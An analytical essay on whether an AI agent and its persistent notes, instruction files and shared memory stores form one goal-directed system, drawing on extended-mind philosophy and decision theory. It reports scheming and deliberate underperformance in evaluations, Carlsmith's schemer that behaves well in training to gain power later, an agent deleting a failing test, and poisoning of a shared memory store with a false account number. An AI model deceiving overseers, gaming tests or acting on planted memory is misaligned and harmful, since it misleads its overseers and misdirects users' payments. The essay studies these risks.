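# Whether an AI agent and its persistent environment together form a goal-directed system

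## What is being asked, and what are the parts of the system?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory* that the model retains neither the text it reads nor the answer it produces, so everything an agent seems to remember comes from the software around the model. Only what the agent wrote down, such as notes, memory entries, code and messages, lasts from one run to the next, and later runs read this material and act on it.

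Such an agent may choose inconsistently from one run to the next. The question is whether the agent and its lasting record together pursue a goal that the model alone does not, and whether people who assess AI risks should examine the two as one system.

The *policy* is the rule, fixed by the model's trained weights, that maps what the model reads to what it does. A *session* is one run of the model, from an initial context to its end. Only what was written outside the session remains afterward. The *persistent environment* is everything the agent can write to that outlasts a session and that a later session can read. The *combined system* is the policy and its persistent environment, considered as one thing.

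### One working cycle

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a convenient example because its memory consists of text files. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a failing test. The session starts with an empty context window, which is the text the model can read at once. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software then loads any CLAUDE.md files that apply to the project. These contain standing instructions, mostly written by people, and load in full every time. The software also loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, an index of notes that Claude itself wrote in earlier sessions. More detailed notes stay on disk until Claude opens them.

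Claude now reads the code, runs the tests and makes its changes. It may save a note, for example that the tests need a local database running. It does not do this every session, only when it judges that a future session could use the information. When the session ends, its context is gone. The next morning, a new session loads the same instructions and an index that now has an extra line for the note. It starts the database before running the tests and finds the code as yesterday's session left it.

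A process other than the working session can write the notes. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that memories are off by default in Codex. Once a user turns them on, the software waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, extracts useful context in the background, and adds it to later sessions. Anthropic has a comparable process called "dreaming", which its *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on that research, describes a video game in which Claude noted the position of a building wrongly and kept falling into the same trap because it trusted the note. A dreaming run compared the note with the original logs and rewrote it, and Claude then got through.

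Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the cycle into symbols. At each step the policy π produces an action

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*),

where *o* is what the agent currently observes, *Q* is the task, and *m* is whatever it has retrieved from memory. Retrieval depends on the whole memory *M* as well as on the moment: *m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*). Afterwards a formation step *F* selects what to keep from the step's outputs φ (tool results, partial plans, self-assessments), and an evolution step *E* merges, corrects or discards entries, so that the new memory is *E*(*F*(*M*, φ)).

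The weights do not change between sessions, so π is the same function each time. One session can influence the next only through *M*, through lasting changes to the outside world, or through the people involved, who have their own memories. If someone wipes *M* and undoes those changes to the world, two sessions with the same task are independent draws from the same policy.

The symbols leave open what belongs to the agent. Hu and colleagues class editing a code repository, and even modifying a shared memory buffer, as actions on the environment. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) instead defines the agent system as a bundle that includes an "internal memory space" alongside the policy. An analyst could draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings on either side of a notes file without changing how the software runs.

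### Kinds of persistent environment

The forms of record in current products differ mainly in how reliably their contents get in front of the model.

| Kind | Usual writer | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | People, sometimes the agent | Loads at the start of every session |
| The agent's own notes | The agent | The index loads at the start; the agent opens the rest when it needs them |
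| Searchable memory | The agent or a background process | A search copies the best matches into the context |
| Code repository | Agents and people | The agent opens files as the work requires; code also has effects when it runs |
| Shared store or message board | Several agents | Each agent reads what the others have left |

An agent loads its instruction file in every session, up to a size limit. Codex reads its AGENTS.md files once per run, before any work, and by default stops adding them at 32 kibibytes, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. An entry in searchable memory affects a session only if a search finds it, however important the entry is. Rijo describes the usual search method, which represents meanings as numbers so that a query about "budget pacing" can find a note about "daily spend limits".

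The model may not follow a text even if it loads every time. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration", and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. For anything that must happen, it recommends a hook, a command that the software runs at fixed moments regardless of what Claude decides. So most records affect behavior only through the policy that reads them, while executable code can act without the model reading it.

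Shared stores are the newest of these forms in commercial products. In Anthropic's service for hosted agents, a memory store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a session can have up to eight stores, that the agent can write to them unless the developer forbids it, and that changes stay in sync across all sessions that share a store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises agents that share what they learn with one another. Salesforce announced a "collective memory" for its business agents in early December 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*).

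One record can also serve several different policies. Anthropic advises developers who already keep an AGENTS.md file for other companies' agents to import it into CLAUDE.md, so that both tools follow the same instructions. A notes folder can also easily remain in use after the model that filled it has been replaced, so "the agent and its record" may in practice be one record and a succession of models.

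### What "inconsistent" means

A policy is inconsistent if, without its stored record, it pursues different or conflicting ends across sessions or contexts. An agent can look inconsistent for at least three reasons, and a written record would have to address each one differently.

One possible kind of inconsistency is variation between repeated samples. In Arunkumar and colleagues' formal model, the agent draws both its reasoning and its action from probability distributions, so the same starting point can lead to different behaviour. An agent asked twice to fix a failing test might repair the code one time and delete the test the other. This variation comes from how the models generate text, and we can infer little from it about how much real agents' goals vary. Repairing the code and deleting the test might reflect inconsistent goals, but two different ways of getting the code to work would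 not.

Variation between contexts is more troubling. *Scheming* is, roughly, covert pursuit of a goal behind a show of good behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a form of it that depends on the prompt or the situation, in which the model picks up a goal from its context and pursues it covertly, for instance by deliberately underperforming on a test. The paper cites tests by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, in which older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this. Once a model had adopted a deceptive plan, it often kept to it through repeated questioning. So a policy can be steady within one context and still have no goal that carries over to the next, where a different prompt supplies a different goal.

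An agent's behavior can also change during a long task as earlier requirements and discoveries stop guiding it, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call "behavioral state decay" in *Remember When It Matters*. The agent may note a requirement early on and violate it later while fixing something unrelated, or retry a command that has already failed. The researchers, at Meta, added a second model that kept a structured record of the task and decided at intervals whether to insert a reminder. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37.6% to 45.9%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 2.4 percentage points.

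All of that happened within single tasks, so it is not direct evidence about separate sessions. It does suggest that a notes file may not be enough to make an agent consistent, even when the file is loaded. Wu and colleagues observe that the forgotten information was sometimes still in the model's context window but no longer affected what the model did. Forgetting a requirement is also different from *goal drift*, a gradual movement away from the goal the agent started with, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

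### Three questions that come apart

The question "Is the combined system a goal-directed agent?" contains three separate questions: whether the policy and its record are one agent, whether attributing a goal to them is the best way to predict what they do, and whether they are the right thing to assess for risk. Answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others.

An engineer writes an instruction file asking an AI model to move a shop's payment code to a new library. Over three weeks, each session does part of the job, and when one method breaks, the next session finds another. This behaviour is *goal-directed* in the sense used here, because a goal predicts it very well and it adapts when the means change. But few people would conclude from this that the file and the model are one agent, since the goal is the engineer's and the file only records it.

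An attacker might slip a false account number into a shared memory store, causing an agent to send payments to the wrong account. Anthropic warns developers that an agent that processes untrusted text may write malicious content into its store, and that "later sessions then read that content as trusted memory". No goal belonging to the model and the store together explains the error, and explaining it doesn't require deciding whether they are one agent. But a tester who examined the model with an empty store would miss the danger, so risk analysis should treat the model and the store as one system.

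The remaining combination is one agent without a goal. Some philosophers hold that a notebook can be part of the mind of a person who relies on it, as in the well-known example of a man called Otto. Someone who accepts this might count a model and its notes as one agent even if the notes were so jumbled that the result couldn't be predicted from any stable aim.

The question about prediction may also have no objective answer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a model's internal states, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If they are right, whether the combined system pursues a goal may depend on who is predicting and for what purpose, though the case of the false account number would be just as dangerous.

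### Why consistency matters to arguments about catastrophe

The question matters because some of the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that the AI is coherently goal-directed. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out this assumption unusually openly. It uses "scheming" in a narrower sense than the one above. A schemer performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. To do this, the model must understand that it is in training, have a "beyond-episode goal", and judge that performing well now will serve that goal. Having a beyond-episode goal means caring about consequences past the horizon over which training pushes the model to perform. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, aware of its situation and *coherently goal-directed*.

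The last condition matters a lot. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, but adds that this assumption is not innocuous and suggests that scheming may need an especially high standard of coherence. A schemer has to behave well whenever misbehaving would not serve its goals, and recognise when it would. An agent whose goals change from day to day would struggle to do that.

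Carlsmith develops this doubt in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of the same work. It distinguishes cleanly goal-directed minds, whose goals could be swapped without changing the planning machinery, from messy ones, whose apparent goals emerge from a tangle of local habits and impulses and may stop making sense in unfamiliar conditions. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who declines to attribute any goal to a trained model: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." This sceptic grants that the model will do something in new situations, perhaps even something that looks competent, but declines to predict what it will do, or that its actions will be consistent enough in direction to count as pursuing a goal. Carlsmith does not claim to refute this view, and names confusion about goal-directedness as a leading candidate for where thinking about AI risk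 may have gone wrong.

Scheming requires an aim that holds across contexts, so the worry seems not to apply to a policy without one. But that reasoning covers only the policy, while companies deploy policies with notes, repositories and shared stores attached. If one session writes down a plan and later sessions adopt it, the written record might provide the consistency that the weights lack. Carlsmith allowed in 2023 that the AIs that matter most might be more like "language model agents" than single models, and thought the analysis would still cover them to the extent that developers trained them as a whole.

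Messy goal-directedness would not fully remove the worry in any case. Carlsmith points out that it is compatible with seeking power, as it is in humans, and that models can be dangerous without being schemers. But a goal stored in a notes file would not restore Carlsmith's argument as it stands, because that argument is about what training does to a model's weights, and notes written after training play no part in that. A schemer's good behaviour in training is also supposed to hide its motives from its developers, whereas the notes in the products described above are mostly plain text that a person can open, read and delete. The notes could restore the part of the worry about persistence, which is that many sessions could still carry a harmful project forward even if none of them holds a lasting aim when run without its notes.

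## Can a notebook be part of the agent that uses it?

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), the source of the example of Otto and his notebook, argued that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the body. It offers a direct philosophical argument for treating an AI agent and its notes as one thing. According to a footnote, Clark believed the thesis more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she remembered it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before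 he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

If we say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook until he read it, we could equally say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory until she consulted it. Nobody describes Inga this way, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook just as habitually as she uses her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs and that the difference isn't in their heads, since only their notebooks differ.

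The example relies on a rule of thumb called the *parity principle*. If part of the world does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. The paper first applies this to Tetris, a video game in which falling shapes must fit into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who worked out these times, found that players often press the button to see whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call its work thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to classify the button differently. Brie Gertler, a critic of the argument, considers the claim about Otto's belief more contentious than this claim about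 processing.

### The conditions, applied to an agent's records

Clark and Chalmers do not think that just any notebook would do. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life. Where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information directly, without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
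- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They call the last condition "arguable", since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The fewer of the conditions a case meets, the less well the word "belief" fits, and some intermediate cases may have no definite answer. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably not meet the conditions, but that "information in certain files on my computer may qualify".

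The conditions give mixed results for three kinds of record that AI agents use.

| Record | Constant | Directly available | Automatically endorsed | Endorsed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file loaded every session | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Only the parts the agent wrote |
| Memory store searched on demand | Only if the agent searches | Depends on the search | Usually | Only the agent's own entries |
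| Code repository | While the agent works on that project | Partly | No | Partly |

The instruction file is more readily available than Otto's notebook, because Otto has to open his notebook, whereas the software gives the model the file before any work begins. But Clark and Chalmers also wanted the information to guide action, and Wu and colleagues found that information can be in a model's context without affecting what the model does. The file may also not meet the criterion of past endorsement, because an engineer usually wrote it, as if someone else had filled in Otto's notebook.

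A searchable memory store is closer to the personal organiser that Clark and Chalmers discuss. They think the organiser's contents count less clearly as beliefs if its owner often acts without checking it. They do allow for slow or clumsy access. Lucy, an imagined friend of Inga's, has a memory that is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and they still credit her with beliefs as long as she can reach them. They become reluctant only if she has to struggle and gets mixed results, much as an agent does when its search misses an entry because the query used the wrong words. Endorsement is less of a problem. The agent that kept falling into the same trap in a video game endorsed its notes too readily.

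A repository fails the endorsement condition because an agent looking for a bug has to start by doubting the code. The code may also show what a program does but not why anyone wanted it, so the agent has to guess at the purpose. Repositories do better under the Tetris argument, which concerns processes rather than beliefs. A test suite performs part of the process of finding out whether a change is right, much as the button performs part of the process of finding out whether a shape fits.

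The best candidate is the index of notes that Claude writes for itself and that the software loads at the start of each session, which combines two of these forms. The index is always there, and the model can read it at once and mostly treats it as accurate. The model judged the notes worth keeping in an earlier session, so the index meets the past-endorsement condition if that session and the present one are the same agent (though anyone who doubts that models are conscious will have to drop the word "consciously" from the condition). Otto obviously wrote his own notebook, but with the AI agent we would have to assume that the sessions form one agent in order to show that the notes are part of it.

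### Is a connected thing part of the mind?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. They open with a joke about this inference, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." The nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Likewise, a rock that someone carried everywhere, used constantly and trusted completely would still not be part of that person's memory.

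Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature. They propose that cognition involves *non-derived content*, which is meaning that does not depend on social convention. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it would, and they could agree to use a yellow one instead. People cannot decide by agreement what the firing of a particular group of neurons means. The writing in Otto's notebook gets its meaning from convention, as the flag does.

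In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Clark replies that a part of a thinking system need not itself think. Nobody claims that a pencil thinks, but a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, and it is still part of the system with which the monkey sees. Coupling matters because it can put information where it guides reasoning and action as a belief does, though not every kind of coupling does this. Clark also argues that not every part of a mind must have non-derived content, even if some part must. He imagines Martians who can store pictures of printed pages in their heads and read them later. We would count the stored pages as part of their memory, although the meaning of print is as conventional as that of anything in Otto's notebook.

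Clark has an answer to the pencil, but everything now rests on whether a given record plays the right role.

The objection about content is harder to make against a language model's notes than against Otto's notebook. Within a session, the model's earlier reasoning and any note it has loaded are both text in its context window. If being made of conventional symbols disqualifies the note from being cognitive, it disqualifies the reasoning text too. Adams and Aizawa could accept that neither is cognitive, which would leave a separate dispute about whether anything in the model's weights has non-derived content.

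They also argue that brains process information by different principles from tools, and that tools differ too much from one another for a single science to cover them all. Clark answers with a fable in which neuroscientists spend fifty years studying only the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. When someone looks at the rest of the brain, philosophers insist that only the hippocampus is truly cognitive, because the other parts work differently. Clark's point is that the familiar part of a system should not set the standard for the rest.

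Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher take a middle position in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they add a demanding condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its "semantic activity", roughly, for what it represents. Anthropic's "dreaming" process, which corrects mistaken notes, goes some way toward meeting this condition, but a correction routine supplied by a software company probably does not amount to taking responsibility.

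### Using a notebook without absorbing it

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a more modest account of the same facts. According to the *embedded* view, thinking depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on external props that are not part of it. Someone looking for a friend in an otherwise empty room can look for the only thing that moves instead of comparing everything in sight with a detailed mental picture. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of the searcher's mind. Similarly, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

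Rupert thinks we should prefer the embedded view unless the extended one explains more, since the embedded view disturbs less of what we already believe. He doubts that the extended view does explain more, because written records behave so differently from human memory. He asks us to imagine talking to someone who keeps track of the conversation by writing notes and leafing back through them. The conversation would break down. This difference doesn't apply well to language models, which do keep track of a conversation through the text in their context windows. It applies better to a store that an agent has to stop and search.

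Clark replies that brain and tools can be so entangled that studying each alone and adding up the results would miss how they work together. He cites an experiment by Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu in which people programmed a simulated video recorder. Some could see the programme details at a glance, some had to uncover them with a mouse click, and some had memorised them beforehand. People used whichever source was quicker, even if only by milliseconds, and even when this meant relying on imperfect memory instead of perfect information on the screen. To Clark, this suggests that where information is kept makes little difference to the brain.

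The experiment shows that scientists can study a person and a screen together, which some critics had doubted. It doesn't settle whether the screen is part of the person's mind, because a mind that only used the screen as a tool would also take the quickest route. In the AI case, both views accept that changing a note can change what the agent does. They disagree about whether the note is part of the agent, and someone who only wants to predict the agent's behavior can leave that question open.

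### How much would count?

Rupert's other main objection is that the extended view counts too many things as beliefs. Otto can telephone directory assistance, which is always available and easy to reach, and he believes whatever number the operator gives him. By the first three conditions, he already has a belief about every listed person's telephone number, which is absurd.

Requiring past endorsement would rule this out, since Otto has never considered most of those numbers. But Clark and Chalmers were unsure about that condition, and Rupert argues that relying on it weakens their case. Conscious endorsement happens inside the person, so if nothing outside counts until the person has endorsed it, the boundary between person and world matters after all, and it becomes more natural to say that the person is using a tool.

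Clark answered in 2008 that the conditions give sensible results when applied together. A book on a shelf at home does not count, and neither does Google on a phone, which fails the conditions of automatic endorsement and past endorsement. Other people count only in rare cases. This helps, but it relies on past endorsement, a condition whose status Clark still describes as uncertain, and he admits that dropping it would let in a great many unwanted beliefs. Rupert could also point out that accepting this condition concedes much of what he wanted.

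The problem is more serious for AI agents. Rupert notes in a footnote that a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke, and so be responsible for its existence without having grasped anything in it. Something similar happens when background software extracts memories from an agent's old conversations. If an agent must have grasped something to believe it, many entries in such a store are not the agent's beliefs, even if they reliably guide its later behavior. Someone who drops that requirement has to explain why a shared store full of other agents' notes isn't part of every agent with access to it.

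Clark also discusses an objection from Kim Sterelny, who points out that other people can plant false information in a notebook, so we have to be on guard in a way that we are not with our own memories. Clark thinks the notebook's status depends on how far Otto actually is on guard. If someone began to tamper with it and Otto started to double-check the entries, the notebook would no longer clearly count as part of his mind.

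On Clark's account, a memory store is more a part of an AI agent if the agent trusts the entries without checking them. That trust also makes the agent easier to exploit, since an attacker can plant text in the store.

### From stored beliefs to stored goals

So far the argument has been about beliefs. Otto's notebook contains the museum's location, but his desire to see the exhibition doesn't come from the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers explain his walk partly by that desire. For an agent and its record to pursue a goal that the model alone lacks, the record would have to supply that goal as well as information about how to achieve it.

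*The Extended Mind* discusses "extended desire" only in a parenthesis. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favorite restaurant might store a customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes best, and that one might even construe this as a case of extended desire. Clark goes further in the later book, drawing on the philosopher David Houghton. An architect's detailed intentions for a building may exist only in her drawings, and she may never have had all of them in mind at once. Clark thinks it would do her an injustice to say that she merely intends to build whatever the drawings show.

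In a long software project, the plan can be in the agent's notes, with each session reading the part it needs and no session considering the whole. An architect wants a building before she starts to draw, and her drawings fill in the details of that aim. An agent with an inconsistent policy, by contrast, may have had no such aim before it wrote its notes.

The two-step description that seemed pointless for Inga also becomes more plausible here. Perhaps the model has a single standing tendency, to follow its instructions, and reads the file to learn what they are. This description is useful because it predicts that the model would take up a different project just as readily if someone swapped the file. Swapping Otto's notebook could send him to the wrong street, but he would still be looking for the museum.

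### Self-control from the surroundings

Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, come closer to the question about goals by asking how people carry out plans when their preferences keep changing. Their main example is procrastination, in which someone puts off an unpleasant task despite knowing that the delay will make it worse, and can expect to regret it.

They describe this with *hyperbolic discounting*, a model in which people give less weight to whatever is further off, with an exaggerated drop in the near term. In a common version of the formula, a cost *A* that is *D* days away has a felt weight of

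*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose that washing the dishes takes 10 units of effort tonight or 20 tomorrow, when the food has hardened, and that *k* is 2. A week in advance, doing them on the night weighs 10/15, or about 0.7, and leaving them until the next day weighs 20/17, or about 1.2. So the person plans to do them promptly. When the night comes, doing them weighs the full 10, and leaving them weighs only 20/3, or about 6.7. The person leaves them. Nothing about the dishes has changed except how close they are.

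Only 15–20% of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators or find that procrastination interferes with their major goals, which is fewer than we might expect if everyone discounts like this. Heath and Anderson suspect that people rely on willpower much less than we suppose, and instead arrange their lives so that they seldom need it. Heath and Anderson call this "distributed willpower".

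They sort the physical arrangements into triggers, chutes and ladders. A *trigger* starts a routine, such as running shoes left in front of the coffee maker. A *chute* makes the right action easier, such as laying out all your running clothes the evening before. A *ladder* makes the wrong action harder, such as software that blocks the internet during working hours. Other people can help too. They can set deadlines, for example, and Ulysses's crew tied him to the mast and ignored his later orders.

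AI agents have counterparts to all of these. A reminder that appears when the agent is about to forget a requirement is a trigger, a half-finished script that only needs running is a chute, and a hook that blocks a forbidden command is a ladder. Such arrangements could make a series of sessions look much more determined than the policy is.

Heath and Anderson's best evidence that self-control can depend on surroundings comes from college students. In their first two years, students have far more trouble with procrastination than the general public, but this predicts little about their working habits elsewhere. Character alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. Heath and Anderson's explanation is that the students have left behind the routines and supervision that kept them on track. They conclude that people are self-disciplined in particular contexts. The evidence fits that conclusion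 but doesn't prove it, since starting college changes a good deal besides the surroundings. It also doesn't require the surroundings to be literally part of anyone's will.

### Whose will is it?

If a person keeps to a plan only because of outside supports, it may be unclear whether they are acting on their own will. Anderson (2013), in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, distinguishes the ability to choose one's intentions from *executive autonomy*, the ability to carry them out, and holds that outside supports can strengthen executive autonomy. By this standard, Ulysses is doing what he wants when he is tied to the mast, because he chose to hear the Sirens and survive, and the ropes let him carry out that choice.

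People do not choose all of their supports, however. Heath and Anderson note that it was easier to go to bed on time when television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight and bars closed early. They think many of the most effective supports are inherited in this way, and they acknowledge the danger that this could seem to justify paternalism. An early closing time may help someone who wants to sleep, but it only hinders someone who wants to stay out.

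An outside support can serve a person's own will when it helps with something the person wants anyway. Heath and Anderson treat regret as the sign of this. The person who left the dishes is sorry the next day, which suggests a preference that lasted through the lapse. Even then, it can be hard to tell which preference deserves priority. Heath and Anderson cite a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski of women who decided before labor to forgo pain control. Most changed their minds once active labor began, and almost all of these returned to their original view within three months of the birth. Heath and Anderson note that one might easily side with the choice made during the pain.

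Ulysses's ropes protected an aim he already had. If an agent with an inconsistent policy has no lasting preference, notes that keep later sessions working on the same project give it an aim instead. A session run without those notes would not be abandoning yesterday's project, because it never had that project. And if an engineer wrote the instructions, the aim was originally the engineer's. The agent may carry it out faithfully for months, but this is closer to executive autonomy for the engineer than for the model.

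A plan that one session writes for later ones is harder to classify. It resembles Ulysses's order that his sailors keep him tied to the mast, except that Ulysses gave the order to restrain himself, while the plan is meant to guide sessions other than the one that wrote it.

### Otto is still there when the notebook is closed

Between readings of his notebook, Otto keeps his tastes and habits, and he remembers that he has the notebook and that it is worth consulting. Without its record, a model starts its next session with only its weights. These contain extensive knowledge and trained habits, such as following instruction files, but nothing about the previous session. A closer human parallel would be an Otto who woke every morning with his education intact but no memory of having made any plans.

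This affects how we would identify the agent. Clark answers Rupert's worry about losing track of persons by saying that we first look for something that perceives and acts, apparently driven by "a persisting and modestly integrated body of goals and knowledge", and only then ask what machinery produces its performance. Otto is easy to identify because he is the man holding the notebook. An inconsistent policy is harder, because its weights supply lasting knowledge but no lasting goals, and a notes file can record a goal but cannot perceive or act by itself.

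This could mean that the notes are more central to the AI agent than the notebook is to Otto, because no agent with stable goals exists without the notes. Or it could mean that the thesis does not apply, because there is no such agent for them to extend. Clark and Chalmers's remarks about the self favor the first reading. They hold that Otto himself is a coupling of organism and notebook, and they argue that denying such couplings consistently would shrink the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states", meaning whatever is going on in the mind at the moment. An AI session without its notes is already close to being such a bundle.

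Clark's later book offers less support, because it distinguishes explaining how an agent persists from explaining how it manages a particular performance, and places the extended mind thesis with the second. A person could survive without a visual cortex, as Chalmers pointed out to Clark, although it is part of the machinery behind what that person now sees. Similarly, a note could be part of the machinery behind what an AI agent does today without making today's session and yesterday's the same agent.

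Sharing a memory does not seem to be enough to make several agents into one. Clark considers the worry that other people can read a notebook but not a mind. In response, he imagines two personalities in one body who can both recall the same childhood, and he thinks they are, at least arguably, two persons with some memories in common. By that reasoning, ten AI sessions could read the same memory store at the same time, each have it as part of its memory, and still be ten agents.

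## How can stored notes make an inconsistent policy act consistently?

A shared memory store can make ten sessions act alike, even if they are ten separate agents. Older work on decision makers that cannot remember their past actions describes the basic mechanism.

### A fixed rule with a changing note

A policy without memory chooses an action *a* from what it currently observes, *o*. We can write this as π(*a* | *o*), the probability of choosing *a* after observing *o*. Such a policy has to treat two situations alike whenever they look alike, even if one calls for turning left and the other for turning right. Now suppose the policy also reads a note *m*, and leaves a new note *m′* as part of what it does:

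π(*a*, *m′* | *o*, *m*).

The rule is still the same at every step. But the note depends on what happened earlier, so the behaviour can too.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes a cart that must collect a load from a loading point and bring it to an unloading point. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so the track between the two points looks the same in both directions, and without memory the cart can't tell which way to go. One bit of memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left. Peshkin and colleagues gave learning programs this bit and two extra actions, one to set it and one to clear it. On a track with five locations, most runs learned the shortest possible trip.

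They compare the bit to a grocery list or a string tied around a finger. In each case, someone changes what they will later see so that a simple reaction to it will be the right one. They count the memory bits as part of the agent and say that, with enough bits, the best memoryless rule for the inner part makes "the entire agent" behave optimally. Counting the bit as part of the track instead would not change how the cart drives.

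This arrangement is a kind of *finite-state controller*. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) defines such a controller as a set of internal states, with one set of probabilities for choosing an action in each state and another for moving between states after an observation. External memory is a special case in which each possible content of the memory is a state, so *L* bits give 2^*L* states. The controller can hold only a limited amount of information, but it can hold it indefinitely. Meuleau and colleagues note that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

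The programs that drove the cart learned by trial and error what their bit should mean. A deployed language model has fixed weights, so it must make sense of a note with the abilities it already has. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed how much a model can do this way. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external memory that holds labeled pieces of text. In each cycle, a simple program fetches the next prompt from a memory location called "op", fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to, and passes it to the model. The program then saves any values that the model's answer assigns. These can include a new prompt for "op", so the answer can determine what the model reads next.

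Schuurmans wrote prompts that make this loop imitate a universal Turing machine, a very simple device that can run any computer program if it has enough storage, without changing the model's weights. The model could not do this alone, because a model that reads a limited amount of text and answers without randomness is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states. To prove the result, Schuurmans turned the randomness off and checked the model's answer to each of the 29 prompts it could receive.

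So a model with fixed weights can in principle carry out a long and orderly plan, as long as the plan is in its memory. The result doesn't show how likely a model is to write such a plan for itself, since a person designed every prompt. The behaviour was also brittle, as some other models failed and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), holds that universality doesn't require external memory, because the text a model generates can serve as its memory. An agent would still need external memory to carry a plan across sessions, since the generated text is lost when a session ends unless something saves it.

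### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He gets home by taking the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

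If he plans to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to drive on, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability *p* at each intersection, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. No memoryless plan does better.

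Now suppose the driver has a scrap of paper on the dashboard. If it is blank, he marks it and drives on, and if it is marked, he exits. He gets home every time, for a payoff of 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule this out by assuming that their driver cannot use "an external device" to keep track of what he would otherwise forget.

Without the paper, he may not even stick to his own plan. Suppose he has decided never to exit. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average and driving on is worth only 1. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences haven't changed. If he used a rule that he would still want to follow after reasoning this way, he would exit with probability 5/9 and average about 1.19, less than with his original random plan.

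Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves describe one way to remove the conflict. If the driver at each intersection treats his choice at the other as fixed, exiting and driving on are each worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the best random plan. They don't think this reasoning is always valid, and they answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). With the paper note, the question of inconsistency doesn't arise, because the driver knows where he is.

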